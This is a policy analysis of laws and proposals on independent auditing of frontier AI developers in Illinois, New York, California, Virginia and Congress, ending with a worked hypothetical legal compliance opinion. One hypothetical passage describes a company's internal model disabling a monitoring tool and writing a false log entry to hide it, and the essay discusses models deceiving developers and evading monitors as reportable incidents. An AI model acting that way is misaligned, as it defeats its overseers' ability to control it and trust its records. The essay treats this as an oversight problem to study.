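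The penalties also give the developer a reason to want a lenient auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators or evidence in litigation. If a report documented three breaches of the framework and the Attorney General treated each as a separate violation, the developer could owe up to $7 million: $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other two. Skipping the audit would cost at most $1 million as a first violation. But the omission would be obvious and would invite an investigation, so a developer that wanted to hide its breaches would do better to hire an auditor unlikely to find them.

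### If the auditor is wrong

The act's civil penalties apply to large frontier developers, not to auditors. If the auditor missed five more late tests because it never looked at the release dates, the act would not let the state fine the auditor or bar it from future audits. The signature identifies the lead auditor, but the act sets no specific penalty for a false certification. Some auditors may be subject to professional discipline, as lawyers and accountants are, but Illinois doesn't require them to belong to a profession that imposes it.

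The act also gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. It leaves their rights under other laws intact, so someone harmed by a model could still try to sue the auditor for fraud or negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim would face more obstacles than the Denver bank's, because an Illinois report is posted on a public website rather than sent to one intended buyer.

The developer could sue its auditor for breach of contract, but it has little reason to complain about a report that was too favorable. Investors are more promising plaintiffs. If a developer used a clean audit report to sell shares, securities law might protect buyers who relied on it, as it protected the buyers of Weiss's notes. Illinois did not create that protection, which would not cover people who had bought no shares.

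### New York's dropped audit and its possible return

New York lawmakers considered an audit requirement before Illinois passed one. As introduced, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have made large developers hire outside auditors to verify compliance and send annual reports to the state's attorney general. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that amendments removed this requirement after concerns about its cost and effectiveness. The NYU center writes that New York "initially passed" an audit requirement and then removed it under industry influence. MultiState's account, from the week of the vote in June 2025, shows that the requirement was removed before the legislature passed the bill, although industry pressure may still have been the reason.

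Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that legislators rewrite much of it to match California's law. The final version, described in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), has no audit requirement.

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to add an audit requirement in New York on May 15, 2026, two days after legislators announced the Illinois bill. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) calls the auditor a third-party verifier. The developer would still choose and pay the verifier, and could not make payment depend on the results. But from January 2029 the developer could choose only from verifiers accredited by the state office that oversees the RAISE Act. The office could revoke accreditation, which would give verifiers something to lose, and could restrict verifiers' employees from taking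 jobs with developers.

The New York bill would also fix several weaknesses in the Illinois procedure. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, within 60 days of finishing the report. State officials could inspect the unredacted version on request. The verifier would have to assess whether the developer's redactions were lawful and its public statements consistent with the findings.

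The verifier's most useful task would be to report where the framework was too vague to check. The NYU center cites a developer that says it "may" seek outside expert input, a commitment it can hardly break. A mandatory audit gives developers a new reason to write vague commitments. Illinois auditors can recommend improvements to a developer's processes for ensuring compliance, but they have no clear duty to report that a commitment is too vague to check.

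For now the comparison is between a law and a proposal. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *S 10373* (2026) showed that the bill was referred to a Senate committee the day it was introduced and had not moved since, as of late July.

### Can anyone do the audits?

Technology trade groups mostly objected that Illinois was requiring audits nobody could yet perform. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argued that there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the standards accountants use to audit financial statements don't explain how to check a promise about biological weapons tests. CCIA's *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026), a letter from another trade association, asked Pritzker to have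 the state first study whether qualified auditors existed and whether they needed licenses, as Virginia had decided to do.

Supporters answered that the audits do not start until 2028, and that a legal duty would encourage people to become auditors and develop standards. The history of bond counsel gives the second argument some support, since specialists appeared without a licensing system or an official standard. But bond buyers could reject a bad opinion, whereas the Illinois law creates demand for audit reports but not necessarily for good ones.

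The trade groups have a good case about judging statements on catastrophic risk, but a much weaker one about comparing a test's date with a release date. NetChoice also hurt its argument by attacking a ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and child safety rules, neither of which is in the law Pritzker signed.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of smaller AI companies, said the audits were too expensive for startups with few or no lawyers. Such companies have revenues well below the $500 million threshold. His better argument was that AI companies' revenues are growing so fast that more of them will cross it. He also complained that the audit broke an understanding that California, New York and Illinois would start with the same rules.

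OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill. Both could presumably afford the audits, and OpenAI said it wanted the states to converge on a national standard. According to Schweikert, the May amendments reflected requests from Anthropic, the state's emergency agency, Senate Republicans and a nonprofit called Secure AI, though it isn't clear who asked for which change. Support from two of the companies that will hire the auditors suggests that they expect to find the audit acceptable, though it doesn't show that the audit is weak. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, called the law a positive step but worried that such modest requirements could become the long-term norm.

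### The federal threat

The Trump administration opposes most state regulation of AI. After an executive order from the president, the Justice Department set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, for example as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce. Illinois may be more exposed to that argument than New York because its audit duty isn't limited to models with a connection to the state. New York's RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which MultiState thinks could help it in court.

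In June, the Associated Press reported no sign that the White House had gone to court to enforce the order (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). In April, however, the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The department's complaint was about diversity and discrimination, which have little to do with safety audits. No federal suit against the Illinois act appears to have followed. The act's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, was unimpressed by the threat, telling the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

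Congress could do more damage to the audit than the task force could. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal to bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. In September, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who would enforce the audit duty, joined a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate AI without taking away the states' power to oversee it. If Congress passed a three-year ban that began in 2027 and covered the Illinois act, the state could not enforce the audit duty until 2030.

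## California and the federal draft: verifiers approved by government

Illinois requires an audit but largely lets the developer decide who is fit to do it. California will designate and register AI auditors under two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, but neither law requires a developer to hire one. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "new audit requirements", but the requirements apply only to auditors.

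A government that wants trustworthy verifiers can take up to three powers from the developer: licensing verifiers, choosing which one examines each developer, and paying for the work. California and the sponsors of a similar federal proposal would have the government license verifiers but leave developers to choose and pay them.

### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency recognizes as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest and are free from the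 control of the companies they assess. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no date for the first designation.

The law leaves unclear what an IVO will verify. It defines an AI auditor as someone who audits the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, and an IVO is a kind of AI auditor. But under another clause, an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. An IVO could apparently judge only whether models are dangerous, without ever checking whether a developer kept its promises. The law also doesn't prescribe a certificate or standard wording, so readers of an IVO's report will have to study that IVO's methods.

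SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO before developing or releasing a model, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer that wants an IVO chooses it and may pay it "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The IVO must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the developer. METR has a team in Anthropic's offices, so it might have to explain how it meets this requirement if it applied to become an IVO.

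The agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. These must consider failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The list doesn't include reaching a wrong conclusion, so an IVO that did careful work and passed a model that later caused a disaster could keep its designation unless the agency took the error as evidence of incompetence. This rule is defensible, and it is consistent with the SEC's decision to judge Weiss on the checking he did rather than the conclusion he reached.

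It is harder to see how the agency would discover careless work. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report summarizing its methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding. The IVO does not have to submit its assessments of developers, so officials could see only the IVO's own description of how it works.

### Registration under AB 1405

From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A consultant hired by a developer to check that it was following its safety framework would probably have to register, since SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. A researcher who only measured how much a model helped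 with biological weapons probably would not have to register.

Registration is much weaker than a license. The auditor submits its contact details, its certifications, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and a standard operating procedure listing the standards it applies. It then pays a fee and receives a number. There is no examination, and the agency does not have to judge whether the auditor is any good. The state must say on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must print the number on all their advertising for covered audits, and some customers will surely mistake it for an endorsement. Bond firms advertise their Red Book listing similarly.

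AB 1405's rules on auditors' conduct are stricter than its rules on who may become an auditor. An auditor may not accept an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not audit a system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client, a rule that covers a gap left by the Illinois act. Reasonable pay for the audit is not a conflict by itself. Unlike SB 813, the bill does not expressly ban fees that depend on the result, although such a fee would be hard to reconcile with the general rule on independence.

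Legislators weakened the rules on moving between auditor and client. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids the people doing the audit to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on it, so an auditor could sign a favorable report and then immediately apply to the developer. The law also forbids a firm to assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

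AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to disclose what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. These disclosures would help readers, but the law gives only the client a right to receive the report. The auditor signs a statement that it conducted the audit according to the law's requirements, and covers the developer's compliance only in the body of the report. The signed statement is therefore narrower than the one in Illinois, which certifies the results.

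Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and audit firms may not stop or punish employees who make such reports with reasonable cause. The law sets no fine, but the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

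Licensed accountants satisfy the independence requirement by following their profession's own independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accounting firms probably have the most to lose of any registrants because the board can already act against their licenses, but they may not know how to tell whether a model is dangerous.

### The protection that developers lost

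SB 813 began as a very different bill. Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. To persuade developers to volunteer, the bill would have made certification a complete defense to claims for damages when a certified AI system injured someone, unless the misconduct was intentional.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, illustrated the problem with a self-driving car. A company buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer, even if both had been negligent, and the only penalty was that the certifier might lose its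 designation. According to the analysis, a developer with such protection would do what the certificate required and stop looking for new dangers.

It also warned of a "race to the bottom", because certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to lower their standards. It reported that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought that only a handful of bodies would qualify. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation and independent experts could update safety standards more quickly.

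Plaintiffs' lawyers and industry groups both opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a developer can already show a court that it met a good standard, so the defense would matter most when the standard was bad. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet objected, among other things, that the criteria were vague and that industry had too little role.

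McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with contrary evidence. The committee passed the bill 10 to 0, but according to the bill tracker Plural Policy, it was stuck in the Appropriations Committee by May 23, 2025. The bill returned in 2026 as a plan for a state commission on AI safety standards. *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records a further amendment in July about how an audit affects a lawsuit. That amendment stayed in the bill after the commission was removed.

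Under the enacted clause, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The audit does not have to come from an IVO. The clause could also hurt a developer, since an audit with warnings the developer ignored would be strong evidence for the injured person.

The weaker clause gives developers a better reason to choose a strict verifier. If a certificate is a complete defense, one from a lenient verifier protects the developer as well as one from a strict verifier and is easier to get. Under the weaker clause the audit is only evidence, so a jury can ask how thorough the auditor was, and a report from a firm known for passing everyone should count for less. The jury would then play a small part of the underwriter's role, since it could refuse to accept a bad opinion. But developers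 would also have less reason to buy an audit at all, and SB 813 gives them no other incentive to do so.

### A federal license

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would go much further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on June 4. The director of a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and every large frontier developer would have to retain one within a year of enactment and twice a year after that. The IVO would have the right to see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems.

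The IVO, like the Illinois auditor, would check whether the developer had followed the law and its own framework. It would also have to judge whether the framework was good enough, which the Illinois auditor does not have to do. The draft's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion of benefits and has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths, or $50 million of benefit for each, and nothing in the draft settles whether that is enough. No lawyer could be "firmly convinced" of the answer, and different IVOs could disagree in good faith.

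The draft deals better with findings that go out of date. If an IVO learned that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have to tell the director within seven days. The developer would have another seven days to respond, with a signed opinion from the IVO on whether the response was adequate. Bond counsel has no comparable duty once the bonds have closed. The IVO would also send its audit report directly to the director, so the developer could not edit or withhold it. But developers would not need the IVO's approval to release a model. If a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to refer the case to the US Attorney General, who could ask a court for an order.

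The director would have to revoke a federal IVO's license if the IVO lost its independence from the AI industry, departed materially from its approved methods or verified models that failed the risk test. A California IVO could not lose its license for the last of these reasons.

In return, the draft makes a licensed IVO immune from claims for loss from a catastrophe involving a model it had audited, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. California had first proposed to protect the developer instead. There is a reasonable case for some protection, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt any audit firm and insurers might refuse to cover it. But Weiss was liable for negligence, and an equally careless IVO would be immune. The draft forbids knowing misrepresentations in audit reports, but its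 civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day apply only to developers.

The draft is unlikely to become law in that form. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers expected it to fail because of opposition in industry and Congress. On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Trahan cosponsors. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes the bill as drawn from the draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes no detail on who would approve the auditors. In their summary, the sponsors promise "independent audits", which could mean audits by licensed IVOs or by auditors like those in Illinois.

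Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on September 17 that one of the eleven bills, apparently the FRONTIER Act, would require outside audits, and that none had reached the House floor. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Even the original draft would have expired after three years, enough time for four or five rounds of audits, unless Congress renewed it.

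### Virginia orders a study

Virginia considered licensing and decided to study it first. As introduced, the bill would have let IVOs apply for licenses from the state's information technology agency, according to *HB797* (2026) by VPAP, a nonpartisan tracker of Virginia politics. The law that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April instead requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible; its text appears in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026). The commission must consider whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough, what standards exist and what the framework would cost. It must consider licenses only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due on November 1, 2026.

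Fathom (2026), which sponsored SB 813, correctly calls Virginia the first state to advance the IVO idea through legislation, but the Virginia law doesn't create any IVOs.

| Arrangement | Who approves the verifier | Who chooses it | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | A state agency designates IVOs | The developer, if it wants one | The developer may, at market rates |
| AB 1405 | A state agency registers auditors but does not vouch for them | Normally the company under audit | Normally the company under audit |
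| Federal discussion draft | A federal director licenses IVOs and must revoke licenses on certain findings | The large developer, which must retain one | The developer, by implication |
| Virginia's law | Nobody yet | Not addressed | Not addressed |

### Does a license cure the payment conflict?

The argument for licensing is that it gives the verifier something to lose. A developer can take away one client's fees, but a government that revokes a license takes away all of them. Suppose a verifier has n clients that pay equal fees, and it discovers a serious breach at one of them. If it reports the breach, there is a chance d that this client replaces it, so it expects to lose d clients. If it hides the breach, there is a chance p that the government finds out and revokes its license, so it expects to lose p × n clients. Hiding the breach pays when

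p × n < d, or p < d/n.

If d is one half, a verifier with six clients profits from hiding the breach only when the chance of discovery and revocation is below about 8 percent, compared with 50 percent for a verifier with one client. The threat of losing a license therefore strongly deters a verifier with several clients, provided the government checks the work.

In Gujarat, the threat of decertification did little to keep auditors honest because the pollution board barely read their reports. California's agency might do no better, since under either law it would not routinely receive audit reports and would depend heavily on complaints. The federal director would be in a much stronger position, receiving every report and able to order another audit to reproduce the findings. This second audit resembles Gujarat's back-checks, except that the developer would obtain it, as it did the first,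 and the draft does not require the developer to use a different IVO.

The main objection is that developers could still shop among licensed verifiers. Suppose there are k of them, each with a 90 percent chance of insisting on reporting a certain breach, and that their decisions are independent. If the developer can sound them all out first, the chance that at least one would let the breach pass is

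1 − 0.9^k.

That is 10 percent with one verifier, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. The true increase would be smaller, because real verifiers would share standards and a regulator and so would not be independent. But a developer could compare verifiers without asking them awkward questions. AB 1405 puts each auditor's operating procedure on a public website, and the federal draft lets each applicant propose its own benchmarks and methods. Published methods that help the public judge an auditor also help a developer find a lenient one.

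Licensing fewer verifiers would limit shopping but make revocation harder. If Fathom is right that only a handful of bodies are qualified, a federal director who revoked one license might leave a developer unable to obtain the audit the law required. Verifiers would know this, so p would fall. The government could avoid this tradeoff by assigning verifiers to developers, because it could then license as many as it liked without giving developers more chances to shop.

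Anthropic has asked governments to explore licensing evaluators and also to provide government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes this proposal from the company's June 2026 policy framework. Anthropic would benefit if taxpayers covered the cost, but it is right to treat evaluators' qualifications and funding as separate problems. Even with pooled funding, a developer that kept the right to choose its evaluator could still reward a lenient one.

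The case for letting developers choose their verifiers is mainly practical. Developers know which verifiers understand their systems, and they have to trust those verifiers with valuable secrets. Companies also told California legislators that an AI auditing profession hardly existed yet, so an official might have few good candidates to assign. These are good reasons to let a developer object to a particular verifier, but weaker reasons to let it replace one after a bad report.

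The federal draft would let the director restrict such replacements. It calls for rules on conflicts of interest and allows any other rules reasonably necessary to run the licensing system. The director might require a developer to explain any change of IVO and let the outgoing IVO give its own account. But the draft says that the developer "shall retain" the IVO, so letting the director choose instead would probably require amending it.

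## A compliance opinion for an AI developer, worked through

California's agency will have to find AI verifiers in a profession that hardly exists yet. Lawyers already have licenses, liability insurance and a type of letter that buyers know how to use, so a developer might ask its law firm for an opinion on its compliance, similar to a bond opinion.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a legal opinion on an AI developer's compliance. The nearest is Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written while he was a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813. Under his proposal, private bodies overseen by government would certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Anthropic has suggested that each company name an officer responsible for its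 safety framework, and that the company confirm it has implemented the framework before releasing a frontier model. The company would be vouching for itself, but bond counsel also starts from the client's certificates, and a lawyer writing a compliance opinion could start from this confirmation.

### The letter Ferncastle wants

Ferncastle, a hypothetical AI developer, has $2 billion in annual revenue, so the California and Illinois laws both cover it. In July 2028, it is about to sell its newest model to Alder Hospitals, a hypothetical chain that wants some assurance first, so Ferncastle asks its outside law firm to sign a letter. The outline below, also hypothetical, roughly follows the order of the California Lawyers Association's *Sample California Third-Party Legal Opinion Letter for Personal Property Secured Financing Transactions*, which a borrower's lawyer would give to a bank.

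- Date and addressee: July 14, 2028, to Alder Hospitals.
- Role and purpose: We are counsel to Ferncastle. The supply contract makes delivery of this letter a condition of Alder's duty to proceed.
- Documents examined: Ferncastle's safety framework, with and without redactions; its reports on the three models it released between January 1 and June 30; its incident log; and a certificate from its chief safety officer.
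- Opinions: (1) The framework contains every element the law requires. (2) Ferncastle reported every critical safety incident on time. (3) Ferncastle followed its framework. (4) Ferncastle's assessment of catastrophic risk is sound.
- Limits: This letter speaks only as of its date, and only Alder may rely on it.

Real opinion letters can be nearly this short because lawyers share customs about what the words mean and how much checking they imply. Keller and Weise (2019), in *Obtaining National Consensus on Key Opinion Practices*, describe a multi-year project in which two lawyers' groups identified the customs that lawyers accept across the United States. No such customs exist for AI compliance, so Ferncastle's lawyers would have to explain what they did, or Alder would have to guess.

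### Does the framework contain every element?

This is mostly a question of law, and counsel can answer it by comparing the framework with the ten topics required by California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53. Illinois adopted the same list almost word for word. If Ferncastle had written a careful section on using its models inside the company but had never considered that a model might evade the company's oversight, counsel would tell it to add the missing page, because the tenth topic expressly includes that risk. Counsel could sign once the new version was on the website. The opinion would then be true on July 14, though Alder would not learn from it that the framework had fallen short in June.

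Deciding how much detail is enough is harder. The statutes require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and one vague sentence might or might not qualify. Without court decisions to rely on, a lawyer could seldom be firmly convinced that a state's highest court would accept a thin section. The lawyers for the Washington power bonds also had no court decision on their contracts, but they signed their opinion anyway. Ferncastle's lawyers can resolve the doubt more easily, because their client can add detail to the framework.

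The opinion also depends on a few facts, such as which version was online and whether the redactions were necessary, but counsel can check most of them without much help. Alder hardly needs this opinion, because the framework is public and a hospital lawyer with the statute could do nearly the same work in an afternoon.

### Were incidents reported on time?

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. Illinois gives them 72 hours after "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

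At noon on May 1, a Ferncastle engineer notices that a model used inside the company has switched off a monitoring tool and written a false log entry to hide it. At noon on May 4, the security team establishes that this was not part of a test. On May 8, the safety committee decides that the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident, but not the kind of imminent danger that must be reported within 24 hours. Ferncastle reports it to both states at noon on May 10.

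The report is on time in California on any reading, since only nine days have passed. In Illinois, it depends on when the clock started. Ferncastle met the deadline if the clock started with the committee's decision on May 8, but the report was three days late if it started with the security team's finding on May 4, and six days late if it started with the engineer. The Illinois text refers to the facts a developer has learned and does not mention a company decision, so May 4 seems a more likely start than May 8. Counsel could not be firmly convinced that the report was on time, and would have to leave the May incident out of the opinion and tell Alder so.

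This opinion would be more useful to Alder than the one on the framework, because the hospital's lawyer could not have worked any of this out from public documents. But the dates come from Ferncastle, and if the chief safety officer certifies only that the company "learned of the incident on May 8", the officer has already decided the legal question in Ferncastle's favor. Counsel should ask for the engineer's messages, just as Weiss should have called the architect.

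The word "every" in the draft is a larger problem. Both statutes list four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or the harm from an actual catastrophe, which a company would struggle to hide. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception may hurt nobody, and the only evidence of it may be in the company's logs. Deciding whether an episode demonstrates such a risk also takes technical judgment. A certificate that "no other critical safety incident occurred" would therefore be almost worthless. A useful one would list every episode in which a model evaded a monitor, including those Ferncastle thought harmless, so that someone with technical training could review them.

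Alder might also misunderstand a clean opinion. Under both statutes, theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied Ferncastle's best model and nobody had yet been hurt, Ferncastle would apparently have nothing to report, and counsel could truthfully say that the company had reported everything the law required.

### Did Ferncastle follow its framework?

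Ferncastle's third sentence would cover half a year of conduct by engineers, managers and security staff. Lawyers in business deals rarely vouch for anything so broad. In a standard example from real estate lending, reproduced in Opinions Matters' *No Violation of Law Opinion* (2016), counsel states that the borrower will not break state statutes or regulations by signing the loan documents and making the payments due under them. The lender gets no assurance about how the borrower runs its business.

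Part of the difficulty is legal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as violating a developer's own framework under California law. If Ferncastle promised to investigate anomalies "promptly", counsel has to decide whether eleven days was prompt. The duty is also stricter than the Illinois audit might suggest, because both statutes require the developer to "comply with" its framework, while the Illinois auditor reports whether it has "substantially complied". A lawyer who wrote "followed" without a qualifier would be asserting more than the auditor does.

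The greater part is factual, and there are a great many facts. Suppose the framework contains 40 commitments that apply to each new model, so that three releases produce 120 occasions on which Ferncastle either kept its word or didn't. If counsel is 99 percent sure about each one, and the doubts are independent, the chance that Ferncastle kept all 120 is

0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30.

Counsel could be very sure of every item and still think the whole statement was probably false. For a bond issue with a dozen steps, each equally certain, counsel's confidence in the whole would be about 89 percent. A careless company tends to break several promises at once, so the doubts about its statement would not be independent and the true figure would be higher than 30 percent, though still well short of what "firmly convinced" requires.

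Counsel could instead offer a weaker statement, called a factual confirmation. The California Lawyers Association puts these confirmations in a separate section, after the legal conclusions, and observes that they are common in securities deals. There they traditionally take the form of "negative assurance", in which lawyers state that nothing came to their attention to suggest a certain problem. Ferncastle's lawyers might confirm that nothing they saw led them to believe the company had failed to follow its framework in any material respect.

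A lawyer can easily say that without looking at anything. Weiss gave the Neshannock investors a similar statement about the offering document after reading one list of projects. The confirmation is useful only if the letter also describes the search. For example, counsel might report that they compared every required test's completion date with the model's release date, read the minutes of each release decision and interviewed six named people. Alder could then judge how likely that search was to turn up a breach.

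Even a diligent lawyer could not verify some commitments alone. If Ferncastle promises in the framework to do testing "adequate to reveal the model's full capabilities", counsel can establish that it ran tests in February, but only a specialist can tell whether they were adequate.

### Is the risk assessment sound?

Ferncastle has concluded that its newest model gives too little help with biological weapons to pose a catastrophic risk. The law requires the company to make an assessment, publish a summary no later than the release, and include in the summary the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Counsel can confirm that the company did all of this. Whether the conclusion is right depends on how the testers questioned the model, how hard they tried to get past its refusals, and what a malicious amateur could do with the answers.

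Testing doesn't produce a yes or no either. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help and the model refuses every time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, because a model that fails once in 100 attempts has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. A lawyer's signature adds nothing to these figures. A specialist can report them and explain what they leave out, such as attacks that nobody has invented yet.

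On the fourth claim, a lawyer could at most address the narrower legal question of whether Ferncastle had reasonable grounds for its public statement about the risk. Counsel might read the testers' report, ask them about its limits and conclude that Ferncastle did. That conclusion would be useful, but a company can have reasonable grounds for a belief that turns out to be wrong.

Two signatures would be better than one. NABL notes that in some bond deals a separate tax lawyer covers the tax question and bond counsel gives an opinion only on validity. Alder could likewise ask for a lawyer's letter on the law and an evaluator's letter on the science. Share offerings provide a precedent for requiring a specialist's letter, but they also suggest that buyers can make a letter compulsory long before anyone agrees on what it should contain. According to the ABA Business Law Section's *In Our Opinion*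 (2023), underwriters in initial public offerings routinely require a separate legal opinion on the company's intellectual property, yet lawyers had reached little or no consensus on what underwriters should ask for or what the specialist should give them.

### What the letter would be worth

After these tests, Ferncastle's lawyers could sign an unqualified opinion on the framework's contents, a limited opinion on the incidents they know about, and a confirmation of what they did not find. They are most certain about the framework's contents, which Alder could most easily check for itself.

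Scholars have complained of something similar in ordinary business deals. *Certification Drag* argues that closing opinions, the letters that one side's lawyer gives the other side when a deal closes, cost money but often appear to tell the recipient almost nothing new. Such a practice can last a long time, even in a sophisticated market, without being worth its cost. For *Price, Path & Pride*, Lipson (2005) interviewed lawyers around the country, many of whom regard closing opinions as a source of needless risk and expense. He also notes that closing opinions supported many of the deals at issue in the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts concealed its debts. Practitioners seem to share some of these doubts. In 2023 the ABA's opinions committee planned to discuss how to get lenders to do without one common type of opinion in certain situations.

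The complaint applies less well to bond opinions, because bondholders usually have no lawyer of their own. Alder is somewhere in between, since it has lawyers but they cannot see Ferncastle's logs. Alder could find it very useful to have a confirmation based on a serious search of private documents, but an opinion about public ones would waste its time.

Some of the opinion's value might also come before anyone signs it. Ferncastle added a missing section to its framework because its lawyers would not otherwise give the opinion, and it may now count its Illinois reporting deadline from when an engineer first sees an incident. In a later essay, Lipson recommends judging a closing opinion by its economic and informational value instead of by whether it is traditional, but warns that this approach can overlook the practice's benefits to professional standards. It can also make an ethically questionable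 practice look worthwhile. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, a $500,000 opinion would probably pay for itself if preparing it caught one late incident report, since that might save a $1 million fine. But the company could also spend the $500,000 on an opinion meant only to impress customers.

### Looking for a closing

A bond opinion has force because an underwriter will not pay for the bonds without it. Ferncastle can release a model whenever it likes, so its letter would have similar force only if someone with money at stake in some other transaction could refuse to go ahead without it.

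The sale to Alder is one candidate. A customer can make the letter a condition of the contract and add a right to sue if the compliance claim proves false. The contract matters because only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). But one hospital chain may provide a thousandth of Ferncastle's revenue, and Ferncastle can do without it. A government has more bargaining power. Brundage and colleagues want public purchasers to require audits, with particularly strong requirements in fields such as health and defense. Even a defense ministry would be buying for its own needs, though, and might not care what Ferncastle did with a more powerful model that it never sold.

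A share offering looks most like a bond sale. Underwriters already collect lawyers' letters before they buy, and they take part in enough offerings to remember which law firms embarrassed them. Share buyers could also sue under securities law if the letter was careless. But they care about the value of the shares, and a fine of $1 million would barely affect a company of Ferncastle's size. A catastrophe would, but shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, however many people are hurt. Offerings are also irregular, so a company might sell shares to the public once and then release ten models before it needed to raise money again.

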